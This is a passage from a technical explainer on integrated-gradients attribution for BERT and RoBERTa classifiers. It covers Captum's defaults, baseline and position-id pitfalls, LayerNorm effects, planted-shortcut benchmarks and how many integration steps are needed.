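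Captum uses 50 steps by default and places them by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly. The guide describes this rule as the fastest to converge of the five available. It presents the step count as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and doesn't suggest that 50 is enough for a transformer. Captum also doesn't return the convergence delta by default, so a user who keeps the defaults gets no indication of whether 50 steps were enough.

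Raising the number of steps can exhaust the computer's memory, because Captum processes all the steps in one batch. At 300 steps, a single review uses as much memory as 300 reviews. The internal_batch_size option splits the work into smaller batches. This takes longer, but it is better than reducing the number of steps, which makes the scores less accurate. The FAQ mentions both options.

### What a baseline of 0 means

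Captum uses 0 as the baseline when the user gives none. For the plain IntegratedGradients class, applied to embedding vectors, this is the zero vector that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. LayerIntegratedGradients takes token ids, so the 0 is read as an id and the baseline is row 0 of the model's embedding table.

Hugging Face's configuration file for the base-size RoBERTa assigns token ID 0 to the start marker, 1 to padding and 2 to the end marker. The example vocabulary in Keras' *roberta tokenizer* has the same order. Captum's default baseline sets every token ID to 0, so the baseline for "This is illuminating!" is six start markers. That marker normally appears only once per text, at the beginning, and there is no obvious reason why a string of them should represent missing words. In BERT's vocabulary, ID 0 is the padding token, so the same call on a BERT classifier gives a padding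 baseline.

If the baseline uses the wrong token id, the attributions still look normal and the convergence delta can be tiny. The simplest protection is to build the baseline from the tokenizer's id for the padding or mask token.

To use a zero-vector baseline, one can compute the word embeddings first, pass them to Captum's `IntegratedGradients` class, and have the model accept embeddings instead of token ids. This also changes how RoBERTa numbers positions, as the next section explains.

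### Padding changes RoBERTa's positions

The position ids decide which position vector each token receives. BERT simply counts the places from left to right. RoBERTa counts only the tokens that are not padding. In the Hugging Face code, the first such token gets position 2, the next gets 3, and so on, while every padding token gets position 1. Swapping words for padding therefore changes the position ids as well:

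| | Start | This | is | illuminating | ! | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Mask baseline | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Padding baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All four words lose their positions, and the end marker moves from position 7 to position 3 although its token id hasn't changed. PyTorch also doesn't update the position-1 vector during training, because that row is reserved for padding.

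The effect on the scores depends on the layer. If the path runs through the output of the whole embedding block, where RoBERTa has already added the position embeddings, each word starts as padding with no particular position and ends as the actual word in its actual position. Its score therefore combines the effects of both changes. The end marker also gets a score, solely because its position changes.

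If the path runs through only the word embeddings, Captum takes the positions from the original token ids at every step, and the scores cover only the words. But the baseline run in step 7 uses the padding positions, so the delta compares the scores with the wrong difference in model outputs.

Passing the position ids explicitly solves both problems, because Captum then uses the same ones everywhere. They have to start at 2, one above the padding id, a requirement also noted in a comment in the RoBERTa code of vLLM, a program for serving language models. Captum's tutorial *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* counts from 0, which is right for BERT. In RoBERTa, the same line would shift every token by two places and give the first word the position reserved for padding. An easy check is to compare the logits with those from an ordinary call to the model.

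A mask baseline doesn't need this precaution, because mask tokens aren't padding. Passing embedding vectors instead of token ids doesn't need it either, because the Hugging Face code can't identify which vectors are padding and numbers all of them in order. So two people can both report "IG with a padding baseline" for the same RoBERTa model and get different scores because one passed ids and the other passed vectors.

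### Which tokens and which attention mask to keep

The baseline usually keeps the start and end markers and replaces only the words between them. The Captum tutorial does this for a BERT question-answering model and also keeps the separator between question and passage. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* does it for sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The classifier computes its prediction from the start marker's vector, so replacing that marker in the baseline would mix the effect of removing the words with the effect of removing the marker. Keeping the markers also makes their attribution scores zero, but on RoBERTa with a padding baseline, the end marker's score is zero only if its position is also the same in the input and the baseline.

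Seldon's code keeps every special token in the baseline, including the one that BERT-style tokenizers substitute for words outside their vocabulary. It should not keep that one, because the token then scores zero by construction even though it can affect the classifier's output. In one of the code's film reviews, for example, an unknown token follows "his performance was quite" and presumably replaces an insult. RoBERTa's byte-based vocabulary has no unknown words, so this problem concerns BERT models.

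The attention mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens the model should attend to. It is unrelated to the mask token. Where the list has a 0, the model adds a large negative number to the attention scores, so the token gets practically no weight. The attention mask normally hides the padding at the end of short texts in a batch. If the user doesn't pass one, the Hugging Face code sets it to all ones, regardless of the token ids.

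For IG, the baseline should have the same attention mask as the text. Captum interpolates only the layer's output and leaves the mask unchanged, so the path can't reach a baseline that also masks the padding tokens that replace the words. The Captum tutorial passes a mask of all ones. Seldon pads its reviews to 256 tokens and masks that padding in both the text and the baseline, so the padding gets zero attribution.

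A drawback of the padding baseline is that the model attends to its padding tokens. The model was trained with padding excluded from attention, so its response to these tokens is hard to predict. Mask tokens, by contrast, were included in attention throughout pre-training.

The Captum tutorial also has a variant that runs the path through the word, segment and position embeddings at once and scores each kind separately. The baseline for positions is position 0 everywhere. For the end of the answer "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds", the word "kinds" has the highest word score (0.49) and the highest position score (0.85). These two numbers can't be compared, because the tutorial rescales each kind of score separately. A bug in the code also prints the word scores a second time in the table's segment column. Still, the variant is a sensible way to study positions, whereas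 the automatic numbering of a padding baseline mixes them into the word scores by accident.

### A gap that more steps cannot close

The effect of a mismatched argument on the delta is easy to work out. Write $G(e, a)$ for the logit, where $e$ is the output of the chosen layer and $a$ stands for everything else the model receives, such as the attention mask and position ids. Let $x$ be the text and $b$ the baseline. With enough steps, Captum's attributions add up to

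$$G(e_x, a_x) - G(e_b, a_x),$$

because $a$ keeps the text's value along the whole path. The delta compares this sum with $G(e_x, a_x) - G(e_b, a_b)$. As the number of steps grows, the delta therefore approaches

$$\delta_\infty = G(e_b, a_b) - G(e_b, a_x).$$

This is zero if the arguments are the same at both ends. Otherwise it is the effect of changing the arguments on the baseline text, and no number of steps will remove it. For a RoBERTa classifier, the combinations described above work out like this:

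| Layer | Baseline | Position ids | What changes on the path | Permanent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Padding | Automatic | Words | Yes |
| Word embeddings | Padding | Passed explicitly | Words | No |
| Whole embedding block | Padding | Automatic | Words and positions | No |
| Whole embedding block | Padding | Passed explicitly | Words | No |
| Either | Mask | Automatic | Words | No |

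In the first row, the scores may be good even though the check is faulty. In the third row, the delta can go to zero while the scores still combine the contributions of words and positions.

One Captum user reported what looks like a case of this with a DistilBERT model. The baseline consisted of the start and end markers with padding in between, and the path ran through the embedding block. With 300 steps, the delta was −0.001. When the user swapped the text and baseline, which should only flip the signs, the delta was 0.387. Increasing the step count to 900 changed neither value.

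Gauss-Legendre points are symmetrical about the middle of the path, so swapping the input and baseline leaves the points and their weights unchanged. If the model computes the same function in both runs, the second delta must be minus the first. Assuming the user kept Captum's default rule and had dropout switched off, deltas of −0.001 and 0.387 suggest that something besides the embeddings differed between the runs, rather than that there were too few steps.

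The user had passed the attention mask as one of the inputs, with a separate mask for the baseline. If the baseline's mask hid the padding, the gap in the original direction is the effect of hiding padding in a text that is all padding, which could well be tiny. After the swap, the formula becomes $G(e_x, a_x) - G(e_x, a_b)$, the effect of hiding the words of the real text, which could easily be 0.387. This fits the pattern, but the user didn't print the two masks, so it is only a possible cause.

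If the delta settles at a nonzero value, it makes sense to check the arguments passed to the model before adding steps. The direct test is to run the model on the baseline twice, once with the baseline's arguments and once with the text's, and compare the outputs.

### Before or after the first LayerNorm

Integrated gradients can interpolate either the word embeddings, which come before RoBERTa's first LayerNorm, or the output of the embedding block, which comes after it. The choice matters most for zero baselines, because they rely on shrinking the embeddings toward zero, and LayerNorm undoes nearly all of that shrinking when the interpolation happens before it.

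Leaving out the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns a token's vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of its 768 numbers and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Now shrink the whole vector by a factor $\alpha$, as a path from the zero vector does. The mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so

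$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x) = \frac{\alpha\,(x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x) = \frac{\varepsilon\,(x - \mu)}{(\alpha^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)^{3/2}}.$$

By the chain rule, the derivative at $\alpha = 1$ is the Jacobian $J$ of LayerNorm (the matrix of all its slopes) times $x$. This gives

$$J x = \mathrm{LN}(x)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

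For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the fraction is about one thousandth, so making the vector 1% longer changes the output of LayerNorm by about 0.001%.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the same factor for gradient times input. They use "conservation" to mean that the scores at a component's input have the same sum as the scores at its output. For LayerNorm, the sum at the input is $1 - \sigma^2/(\varepsilon + \sigma^2)$ times the sum at the output, which equals $\varepsilon/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$. Gradient times input, computed on the complete embeddings before LayerNorm, therefore loses almost all of each token's score. The token's 768 separate attributions may not be small, but they nearly cancel when added.

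IG recovers the loss in principle, because the slope is very large near the baseline. While $\alpha$ is far below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\sigma$, $\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x)$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$. It reaches 71% of its final size at $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}/\sigma$ and 95% at three times that value, so nearly all the change happens around this point.

The turning point depends on the model's $\varepsilon$, which is $10^{-5}$ in Hugging Face's RoBERTa configuration and usually $10^{-12}$ for BERT. With $\sigma = 0.1$ again, the turning point is at 0.03 for RoBERTa and 0.00001 for BERT. On the RoBERTa path, nearly all the change in the first transformer layer's input happens in the first tenth, and from then on the input is almost exactly that of the finished text. On the BERT path, the change happens almost immediately.

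Such a path is hard to sample accurately. In the RoBERTa example, a right Riemann sum captures 68% of the change in LayerNorm's output with 50 steps and 95% with 300. In the BERT example, 50 steps capture less than a millionth of the change. Gauss-Legendre points are denser near the ends of the path and work well in the RoBERTa example. But the first of Captum's 50 default points is at about 0.0006, and the BERT example needs a point more than fifty times closer to the start.

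Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved in *LibraGrad* that, with a zero baseline and any fixed number of Riemann steps, the IG estimate for LayerNorm goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does (Proposition 5). They call this failure "theoretically unavoidable". That is fair for BERT's $\varepsilon$ but too strong for RoBERTa's, where a few hundred steps bring the estimate close to completeness. The exact integral is complete for both.

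Their measurements come from seven image transformers, on which IG with a zero baseline and 50 steps missed the true difference in the logit by 6.2 on average. Gradient times input, which isn't guaranteed to satisfy completeness on these models, missed the logit by 8.3. On one of the seven, a CLIP model, IG had a much larger error than gradient times input (8.2 against 1.3). Image transformers apply LayerNorm in different places from BERT and RoBERTa, so these figures don't carry over to text classifiers, but they do suggest that the problem matters in practice.

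Ali and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues both propose treating LayerNorm's denominator as a constant when computing gradients. In one of Mehri and colleagues' ablations, on a method other than IG, this was the most valuable of their corrections. Removing it lowered a deletion score from 71.7 to 49.9, while removing the correction for attention lowered it only to 65.2. With this change, however, the slopes that IG integrates are no longer the gradient of the model's output, so the proof of completeness doesn't apply and the convergence delta is no longer a valid check on the step count.

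It is easier to avoid the problem, which arises only when the whole vector, including its position part, shrinks to zero. If the position and segment vectors stay fixed, the variance can't vanish, and LayerNorm's output rotates gradually from representing a position without a word to representing this word in this position. If the word part and the fixed part have equal spread and are uncorrelated, the output is halfway through this rotation at $\alpha = 0.41$. Even if the word part has five times the spread of the fixed part, the halfway point is at $\alpha = 0.16$, which 50 steps are enough to resolve. A zero baseline for the word embeddings alone is therefore numerically harmless, though whether it is meaningful is a separate question.

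Starting after LayerNorm also works, since the path then doesn't pass through that operation. Both the Captum tutorial and Seldon's example start there. The drawback is that the embedding block could never produce the interpolated vectors. Ignoring the learned scale and shift again, LayerNorm gives every vector a spread of 1, but the midpoint between two unrelated vectors has a spread of only 0.71, so the first transformer layer receives weakened vectors in the middle of the path. A path that starts before LayerNorm doesn't have this problem, because LayerNorm restores the spread at every step.

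With the positions and the attention mask fixed, attributions at either layer explain the same difference in output, so the delta is no help in choosing between them. The scores of individual words can still differ because the integration paths differ. For RoBERTa with a mask or padding baseline, either layer is defensible, but it is important to report which one was used. Running both on a few texts is quick and shows whether any conclusion depends on the choice.

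### IG inside each layer

Captum also accepts deeper layers, such as the output of the sixth transformer layer. The scores then belong to the vectors at that depth, which already contain information from the whole text, so the score at the position of "illuminating" is no longer a score for that word. Seldon gives this as a reason to stay with the embeddings.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses IG within the layers for a different purpose, to trace how information moves between tokens. It treats the attention step and the feed-forward step of each layer in BERT-base as separate functions and applies IG to each. These functions return vectors, but IG requires a single number to explain, so *LIG* uses the distance between a token's output vector and the vector it would have at the baseline. The attributions divide this distance among the tokens that contributed to it.

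To test the procedure, they multiplied the attention shares by the feed-forward shares, summed the products over the attention heads, and compared the result with IG applied to the whole layer at once. The attention baseline had by far the largest influence on the agreement, and the feed-forward baseline hardly mattered. The best attention baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the token under study (as if the text were one word repeated) rather than with zeros or padding.

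With that baseline, the token under study doesn't change along the path, so it automatically gets a score of zero. Suzuki and colleagues replace that score with an estimate, taken either from a zero-baseline run or from the attention weights. Their test measures only whether the parts of a layer agree with the whole. Two calculations can agree even if both misrepresent what the model uses, so the result doesn't directly support repeating a word as the baseline for a classifier's input.

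## Planted shortcuts in BERT: testing baselines against a known answer

A small convergence delta can't show which baseline to use, and tests that remove words introduce a baseline of their own. Another approach is to train a classifier whose most important words are known in advance, then check whether IG finds them. Bastings and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* and found that, on BERT, IG with a zero baseline often missed a token that decided the label by itself.

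Their opening example shows why such a test is useful. Four attribution methods scored the words of one film-review sentence for the same BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from IG. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to people's names could not have told from these scores whether it did.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that it took

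The experimenter invents tokens that don't occur in a dataset, inserts them at random positions in copies of some of its texts, and sets the labels of those copies by a rule. Bastings and colleagues added enough copies to make each dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

- Single token: one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
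- Ordered pair: two invented tokens are both present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* also puts one token alone into some ordinary texts and leaves their labels unchanged. A Google Research post with the same title gives an example with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, 1. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of tokens. Earlier research found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of the review, and the "3" means little without the "10".

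The three datasets were SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). Each dataset had three rules, making nine tasks in total.

Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, so the models were tested on texts that all contained a shortcut. The BERT models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The planted tokens were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the high accuracy. On unmodified test texts, the models trained on the mixed data lost only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points on average, so they still worked as ordinary classifiers.

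The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut (one for the first rule, two for the others):

$$P@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ tokens of } x \;\cap\; \text{planted tokens of } x|}{k}.$$

A method that always finds one token of a pair and never the other scores 0.50. A random ordering scores 0.10 at best. The second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list one has to go on average to find all the planted tokens.

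### Zero, mask and padding baselines

The table gives the precision on BERT. "Context" stands for the token-in-context rule and "pair" for the ordered pair. The mask rows use 1,000 steps.

| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero, logit | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
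| IG, zero, probability | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask, logit | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask, probability | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| IG, padding, logit | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| IG, padding, probability | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
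| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With logits, the mask baseline beats the zero baseline on seven of the nine tasks and ties on the other two, and it beats padding on eight. Padding does best on the easiest task, single tokens in SST-2, but scores only 0.28 on the same rule in IMDB, where the mask scores 0.99. Each result comes from one trained model and one run, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.71 may well be chance, though the gap between 0.28 and 0.99 surely isn't.

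The zero baseline can work well on other text models. When Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM, IG from zero scored 0.99 or more on all three single-token tasks. Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to use the zero vector may have been fine for their own text models, but the BERT results are a good reason not to follow it on BERT.

Results with LIME suggest that the unknown-word token may be a better baseline for BERT than the mask token. LIME hides random subsets of the words, records the output each time and fits a linear model to the results. On BERT, with 3,000 altered versions of each text, replacing words with the unknown-word token gave higher precision than using the mask token on seven of the nine tasks. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning, the later training on labelled texts, used the unknown-word token but never the mask. They tried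 an unknown-word baseline for IG only on the LSTM, so it's unclear whether it would help on BERT. It wouldn't help on RoBERTa, whose byte-based vocabulary leaves that token practically unused.

### Logits, probabilities and step counts

Switching from logits to probabilities lowers the mask baseline's precision on all nine tasks and the padding baseline's on eight. It has no effect on gradient norms or gradient times input. For a two-class model with probability $p = \sigma(F)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $F$ the logit, the chain rule gives

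$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla F.$$

A method that uses a single gradient multiplies every token's score by the same $p(1-p)$, so the ranking can't change. IG averages gradients from many points, and $p(1-p)$ differs between them: it is 0.25 where the model is undecided and 0.001 where $p$ is 0.999. The probability version is thus a weighted average in which a point where the model is undecided can count 250 times as much as one near the finished text. Bastings and colleagues don't say why precision falls. One plausible reason is that the scores then depend mostly on a short stretch of the path, where the inputs are mixtures of masks and words.

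The effect of the step count fits this. With logits, going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed precision by no more than about 0.03. With probabilities and a mask baseline, the same increase raised precision on the token-in-context tasks from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB, as one would expect if a narrow part of the path contributes most of the integral.

Ranking the planted token first does not show that 100 steps give accurate attributions with logits, because a token far ahead of the others stays first even if every score is off by a third. Bastings and colleagues did not report convergence deltas or try fewer than 100 steps.

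### A method with no baseline at all

The best method on BERT was the gradient norm, which takes the gradient at the actual text and scores each token by the length of its part of that gradient, $\lVert \nabla_{x_t} F(x) \rVert$. It uses no path, baseline or step count. Precision was at least 0.99 on seven of the nine tasks, and using the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm made no difference. Saturation is less of a problem here than expected, because a flat output shrinks the gradients of all the tokens and the ranking depends only on their relative sizes.

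Averaging the gradient's 768 components instead of taking its norm lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. The architecture also matters. On the LSTM, the gradient norm scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on the six two-token tasks, while gradient times input found every single-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

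They recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on simple token combinations, and this evidence supports that. But the gradient norm can't replace IG for finding which class a word supported or what share of the logit the word accounts for.

### Why IG from zero matches gradient times input

The three rows for gradient times input and the zero baseline are the same in all nine columns, and mean ranks differ by at most one place. Gradient times input is IG with a single step from zero, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes. Averaging up to 1,000 gradients therefore seems to have brought no benefit. Bastings and colleagues point out the match but don't explain it.

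LayerNorm is the obvious suspect. Suppose the path shrinks the whole embedding, position included, and ignore the small constant $\varepsilon$ in LayerNorm's denominator. LayerNorm then undoes the shrinking, so $F(\alpha x) = F(x)$ for every $\alpha$ above 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla F(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla F(x).$$

*Observable Propagation* (2023) finds the same relation for LayerNorm itself, whose gradient is inversely proportional to the length of its input. At step $k$ of $m$, $\alpha$ is $k/m$ and the gradient is $m/k$ times the gradient at the text. The right Riemann sum becomes

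$$\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i = x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k} = x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m\right).$$

The factor in brackets is about 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000. It is the same for every dimension of every token, so it can't change a ranking. The same argument explains the match between logits and probabilities, since $p(1-p)$ is constant if the output never changes along the path.

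Ali and colleagues showed that a token's scores before LayerNorm nearly cancel when summed over the 768 dimensions, and without $\varepsilon$ they cancel exactly. Every token would then score zero under both methods, leaving no ranking to compare.

In exact arithmetic, the argument holds because $\varepsilon$ preserves a fraction $\varepsilon/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$ of each token's score, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the token's embedding. If the first step lies well past the point where LayerNorm's output levels off, the Riemann sum with $\varepsilon$ included gives each token a total of about $m^2(1 + 1/8 + \dots + 1/m^3)$ times gradient times input, and this factor is again the same for all tokens.

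Computers don't work in exact arithmetic, though. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and BERT's usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-12}$, gradient times input keeps one part in ten billion of each token's score, but single-precision numbers are accurate only to about one part in ten million, so its totals would be mostly rounding error. The totals for IG with 100 steps would be about 12,000 times larger and mostly genuine, so the two methods should disagree. A larger $\varepsilon$ would reduce the rounding problem, but the early steps would fall where LayerNorm's output is still changing, and the common factor would be lost.

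The argument fails if the path leaves the position vectors at full size, because LayerNorm then doesn't undo the shrinking. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* doesn't specify whether its path shrank the position vectors too.

A simple coding error doesn't explain this well either. If the program had taken every gradient at the input text itself, logits and probabilities would also give the same ranking for the mask baseline, and they don't. On the LSTM, IG from zero and gradient times input gave clearly different results (0.67 and 0.35 on IMDB's token-in-context task). The cause seems specific to BERT with a zero baseline, but the paper doesn't identify it.

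Comparing the two methods' scores for each dimension before summing them, using the released models, could probably settle the question. A constant ratio of 5.19 at 100 steps would confirm scale invariance. The convergence delta would also help, since on a scale-invariant path it would be almost as large as the change in output.

### Should a signed score have to come first?

Bastings and colleagues rank tokens from the most positive score to the most negative, with scores adjusted so that positive means support for the predicted class. This seems to put IG at an unfair disadvantage, because its scores must reflect both whether a token matters and whether it supports or opposes the predicted class, while the gradient norm only has to reflect whether the token matters.

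The demand is fair for single tokens, because the planted token is the reason for the label and a method that scores it as evidence against that label misleads the user. LIME's scores are also signed, and it put the planted token first at least 98% of the time with 3,000 versions per text and the unknown-word token.

The mean ranks suggest that the zero baseline fails by getting the direction of the planted token's effect wrong. With single-token shortcuts in SST-2, the planted token ranked first in 29% of texts but had a mean rank of 16, so its rank in the other 71% must have averaged about 22, in texts of 20-odd tokens. On IMDB, the same calculation gives an average rank of about 255 when the planted token did not come first, compared with 120 for a random ordering. In most of these misses, the planted token was therefore near the bottom of the list, where a token lands if its score is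 large and has the wrong sign.

I find the demand harder to defend for pairs. IG can give a word a score of zero even though the model uses it, as with "bad" in "not bad", and something similar may happen with planted pairs. With the mask baseline on IMDB's token-in-context task, precision was 0.64, but both tokens were found only by rank 109 on average. Often one token was at the top and the other far down. The lower-ranked token was necessary for the prediction, but that doesn't imply that IG should give it a large positive share.

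A different test ranks the methods in the opposite order. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on partly masked texts so that masked inputs would resemble its training data. They then masked the top-scored tokens in stages, recomputing the scores at each stage, and measured how much further performance fell than with random masking. On SST-2, signed IG scored 31.8 and the gradient norm 12.2. Taking absolute values of the IG scores reduced the result to 13.7, so most of IG's lead came from its signs. Signed gradient times input scored −3.7, worse than random masking.

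This test favours signed methods, because masking only the words that support a class can make the model predict the other one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave readers to decide whether the comparison is fair. The two tests seem to me to serve different purposes, because the sign is needed to explain a particular prediction but not to find suspicious words.

*DBR* (2025), a method for training models to rely less on shortcuts, computes unsigned scores from IG. It scores each token by the length of its attribution vector and treats the top few as shortcut tokens. This prevents positive and negative dimensions from cancelling within a token, which could matter a lot with a zero baseline. However, the scores no longer satisfy completeness, and Bastings and colleagues didn't test this variant.

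### Real words and other models

Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on. Human annotators can't provide one, because they can only mark the words that ought to matter, and a classifier may use others.

These planted-shortcut tests have limits. An invented token has no history in BERT's pre-training, and it always decides the label, which few real words do. The tasks are all in English with two classes, and the models are BERT and an LSTM, so RoBERTa is untested. We also can't tell from high accuracy how a model divides its reliance between the two tokens of a pair. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this last problem for tabular data by setting a network's weights by hand, since a trained network may not follow the rule behind its data. The benchmark also has a text task with injected trigger words.

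In the closest recent repeat, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on IMDB excerpts in which one real actor's name was associated with positive reviews and another's with negative ones. Although these names appeared in only 0.3% of the training set, swapping the "bad" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. They then tested how well each method's scores separated that name from a random one, using absolute values so that the sign couldn't count against IG. IG still did worse than LIME and worse than their own method, which traces the output of individual attention heads back to tokens. But they don't specify IG's baseline, so its poor result can't be attributed to a particular baseline.

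*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) includes RoBERTa in its tests, which mask the top-scored tokens and retrain the model each time. IG was not consistently more faithful than the gradient or gradient times input, and the results depended on the model and the task.

This dependence makes it risky to pick a baseline on planted data and then use it elsewhere. A user who tuned on SST-2 with single tokens would have chosen padding, the worst of the three baselines for the same rule on IMDB. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left IG out of their comparison because users normally have no known answer by which to tune its baseline. A planted shortcut supplies one, but anyone who wants to use the protocol for a RoBERTa classifier should plant shortcuts in that classifier's own training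 data, preferably including a two-token rule. The computation required is modest, since all the experiments of Bastings and colleagues together took 35 hours on four-core TPUs, Google's AI chips.

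## How many steps BERT and RoBERTa need

Bastings and colleagues ran IG on BERT with 100 and 1,000 steps but didn't report how close the attributions came to completeness. Makino and colleagues measured this for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using up to 5,000 steps. On the classifier they describe in most detail, more than half of the texts needed no more than 100 steps, but a few still had very large errors at 5,000. They conclude that each text needs its own step count.

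### Four models and an undecided baseline

The study covers the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on three datasets. These are AG News (news items in four categories, at most 50 tokens), 20 News (articles on 20 topics, at most 200 tokens) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, at most 20 tokens). The twelve classifiers were 93 to 94% accurate on AG News, 86 to 88% on SST-2 and 61 to 65% on 20 News. For each classifier, Makino and colleagues drew 100 test texts at random and computed the approximation error at many step counts.

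They used the maximum-entropy baseline, which Tan (2022) proposed in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. It is the input on which the model is least able to choose between classes:

$$x' = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\; H(p(x)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes are equally probable. Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent on the input. Makino and colleagues instead take the example in the test set with the most uniform output, so their path seems to run from one real text to another.

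Tan's evidence comes from tables and small images. In small artificial tables where Tan knew which features mattered, the baselines with the highest entropy also gave IG scores close to the known answer. The idea is less convincing for text, because a review that is half praise and half complaint can leave a classifier undecided even though it is full of evidence. The criterion also doesn't pick out a single baseline, since every input on the boundary between the classes in a two-class model has maximum entropy.

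Makino and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines need testing. A path from a row of mask tokens could need more or fewer steps than the one they used.

### Most texts converge early

Makino and colleagues define a text's "ideal" step count as the first at which the approximation error is within 5%, the tolerance Sundararajan and colleagues suggested. For BERT-large on AG News, more than 60 of the 100 texts reached that tolerance within 100 steps, and 98 did within 1,000. The table shows how many of the 100 texts reached it within 1,000 steps for each classifier.

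| Dataset | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 20 News | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 97 |

Only 14 of 1,200 texts failed. Nine of those were in SST-2, which has the shortest texts, and one was in 20 News, which has the longest, so length doesn't seem to cause the failures. With 100 texts per classifier, the gap between 95 and 99 could easily be due to chance.

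On these figures, the 2017 range of 20 to 300 steps would be enough for many texts, but not all. With BERT-large on AG News, some errors stayed above 100% with more than 1,000 steps, and some exceeded 700% at 5,000 steps. A Japanese version of the study by the same researchers describes RoBERTa-large on AG News as the clearest case of extra steps failing to reduce the error. Yet 99 of that classifier's 100 texts had reached 5% at some point within 1,000 steps, so the error can evidently rise again after reaching 5%.

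### Spikes that a grid can miss

Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at position $\alpha$ on the path. The attributions sum to an estimate of the area under the slope $g'(\alpha)$, so the convergence delta is the error in that estimate. Makino and colleagues found that the gradient was near zero along most of the path and large only in narrow stretches, which were in very different places for different texts. For one text, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, because the finer grid sampled a large gradient that the coarser one missed.

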